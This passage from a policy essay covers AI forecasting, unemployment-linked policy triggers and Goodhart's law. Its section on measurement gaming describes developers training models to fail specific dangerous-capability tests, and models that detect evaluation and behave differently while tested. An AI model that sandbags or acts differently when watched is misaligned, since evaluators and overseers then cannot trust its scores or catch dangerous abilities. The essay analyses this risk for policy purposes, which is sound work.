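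People whose short-run forecasts had been more accurate didn't hold systematically different views about long-run risks. Short-run accuracy is therefore little help in choosing between an expert who fears a disaster by 2100 and one who doesn't.

AI has also progressed faster than later forecasts suggested. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026. This is consistent with the forecast, which rated such a result as likely, but few people expected it so soon.

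In spring 2026, members of the same panel predicted the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

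These forecasts are about what AI can do, but the panel also considered a slow effect, and 68 percent of experts expected AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. Unless people first agree on how to measure a meaningful relationship, nobody will be able to say in 2046 whether those experts were right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking forecasters' accuracy on intermediate questions with clear answers. That is good advice for forecasting capabilities, but there may be few such questions about a slow effect.

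Economic forecasts are easier to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, among others. The economists gave a 14 percent chance to a scenario of very rapid AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, they expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6 percent to 55 percent by 2050, with a wide plausible range of 45.5 to 61 percent.

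They attributed about half of the decline, or 10 million jobs, to AI. Nobody will be able to check that part of the forecast directly, because it depends on how many jobs there would have been without AI.

### A threshold without an owner

When OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold, the company already knew that it had to strengthen its safeguards, and it could do so before release. By contrast, no government or company has agreed in advance that a five-point drop in trust in news would be too much, even if a careful study found that AI had caused it.

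It would also be unclear who should act. In the Delphi study, the median expert gave both developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, a responsibility score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that shared responsibility can become an "accountability sink", in which nobody is accountable because everyone shares the responsibility. The experts assigned much less responsibility for fixing the problem to members of the public, who were among the most vulnerable.

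Even a developer that accepted responsibility might achieve little alone. Anthropic (2026) argues in its *Economic Policy Framework* that any company that slows down by itself "simply cedes the market" to the others. This is probably correct about job losses, because employers can switch to another developer's model, though it is also a convenient argument for a company that would rather not slow down.

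Slow effects also bring benefits that people would have to give up to prevent the harms. In the economists' rapid scenario, the US economy in 2050 is 25 percent larger than in their main forecast, but the richest tenth of Americans own 80 percent of the country's wealth. People would disagree about whether to accept that exchange. By comparison, a developer that stops its model from helping novices make viruses gives up very little.

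Timing is another obstacle. Testers can find a dangerous ability in a model before anyone outside the company has used it, but AI affects trust in news or the number of jobs only after many people have used it, usually through several companies' products. Action triggered by a change in either can only limit further damage or compensate the people affected.

### Triggers tied to unemployment

Several US proposals use the unemployment rate anyway. Anthropic calls it widely understood and regularly measured, and bases three tiers of policy on it. If unemployment were about 5 percent, the government would prepare, for example by giving more people investment accounts that grow with the economy. *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (Axios, 2026) describes a planned bill from Senator Brian Schatz, and *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) covers one that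 Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October.

| Proposal | Unemployment rate | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Schatz's planned bill | Above 5.5 percent for two quarters | Policymakers, regulators, and grant and loan programs put employment first |
| Wyden's bill | 8.5 percent | Benefits last up to 52 weeks, compared with 26 now |
| Anthropic's second tier | About 10 percent | Government expands benefits and may regulate how fast companies displace workers |
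| Anthropic's third tier | Above historical peaks | Government sustains incomes and finds new taxes and ways to share wealth |

Anthropic gives no figure for its third tier. The US unemployment rate reached almost 15 percent in April 2020 and about 25 percent in 1933, so the choice of peak matters a lot. The company also says it isn't ready to recommend specific new taxes or ways to share wealth for that tier.

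In all four rows, the government has to act, whereas under a capability threshold a developer restricts its own product. A House proposal from Representative Greg Casar would put more of the burden on developers. According to Allwork.Space (2026), it would tie AI companies' taxes to unemployment and spend the money on creating jobs.

Triggers like these don't require proof that AI caused the unemployment. That makes sense for benefits, because a laid-off clerk needs an income whether she lost her job to a chatbot or a bank failure. It makes less sense for a tax on AI companies, which would also rise after a bank failure.

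A single indicator can also miss the harm. The unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If 50 of 1,000 people in the labor force are unemployed, the rate is 5 percent. If 20 of them then give up looking, the rate falls to about 3 percent, even though nobody has found a job. In the rapid scenario, economists forecast a large fall in the share of adults in the labor force but unemployment of only 6 percent. That outcome might set off Schatz's trigger, but not Wyden's or Anthropic's second tier.

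Anthropic also recommends watching participation, wages and labor's share of income, but it sets no levels for them. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that unemployment benefit claims did not rise with unemployment in 2026, so a trigger based on claims could have missed the increase.

Some lawmakers want a figure specific to AI. A bill from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would require major companies to report AI-related job losses to the Labor Department every quarter (Senator Warner's office, 2025). Three states already make employers disclose AI's role in layoffs (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Employers across the country have cited AI for 142,393 job cuts so far this year, or 21 percent of the total. This count relies on employers' own explanations and leaves out jobs that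 companies never created.

Governments face the evidence dilemma here too. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* favors policies that governments can adjust as AI's effects become clearer. Longer unemployment benefits are easy to adjust because they can end when unemployment falls.

All these proposals are about jobs. Public debate and democracy still have no indicator that rival parties accept as readily as the unemployment rate.

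### When the measure becomes the target

When a number has consequences, people have a reason to change it. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in monetary policy in 1975. Goodhart's law, as people now put it, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For instance, if the government judges a school by test scores, the school may teach children to pass the test and neglect everything else.

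Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that AI tests are especially vulnerable to gaming. They draw a comparison with Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which engineers wrote software that recognized an official test and changed how the car ran during it. An AI developer could similarly make a model behave differently during tests. A model might also do this without instructions, since there is evidence that leading models can detect when they are being evaluated.

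A model can change its behavior when it detects a test, but its training normally doesn't continue during the test, so Gasser and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe models as learning from a test while taking it. When scores become misleading, it is usually because developers choose between versions by their scores or because test questions get into the training data, as OpenAI disclosed had happened with GPT-4.

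Leaked questions raise scores, which in a test for dangerous abilities would lead to unnecessary safeguards. A score that is too low is more worrying. A developer might train a model to fail the exact tasks in a test while leaving similar abilities intact. Tests that come close to the real harm are harder to game. If a novice in a laboratory trial produces a working virus with a model's help, that is direct evidence of danger, however the model was trained.

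Some social indicators are much easier to game than others. No company can move the national unemployment rate much, but for the same reason a trigger based on it puts little pressure on any one company. Under a tax like Casar's, a developer whose products displaced nobody could still pay more because its competitors' products had displaced many. Companies have far more control over the number of layoffs they blame on AI. If a tax depended on that number, they could call the layoffs "restructuring", or stop hiring instead. Governments can game figures too, for example by moving unemployed people into training programs so they no longer count as looking for work.

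Goodhart's law is probably a bigger problem for tests of models than for social indicators at the moment, because so much money and prestige depends on the tests, while few consequences for AI companies depend on social indicators. That would change with the first serious tax or restriction tied to a social indicator.

Gasser and colleagues suggest using several measures that can't easily be improved together, having independent bodies check whether each still tracks what it should, and having every major evaluation framework expire on a set date unless someone revalidates it. Using several measures would also help with social indicators. For example, a company that stopped laying people off but hired nobody would look better on one measure and worse on another.

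Expiry dates suit model tests, which soon become outdated anyway, but they make slow effects harder to measure. To track how trust in news changed over 15 years, a researcher needs to ask the same question in the first year and the last. If a review replaces the question, a statistical office could ask both the old and new versions for a while, which costs more but shows how much of any change came from the new question.
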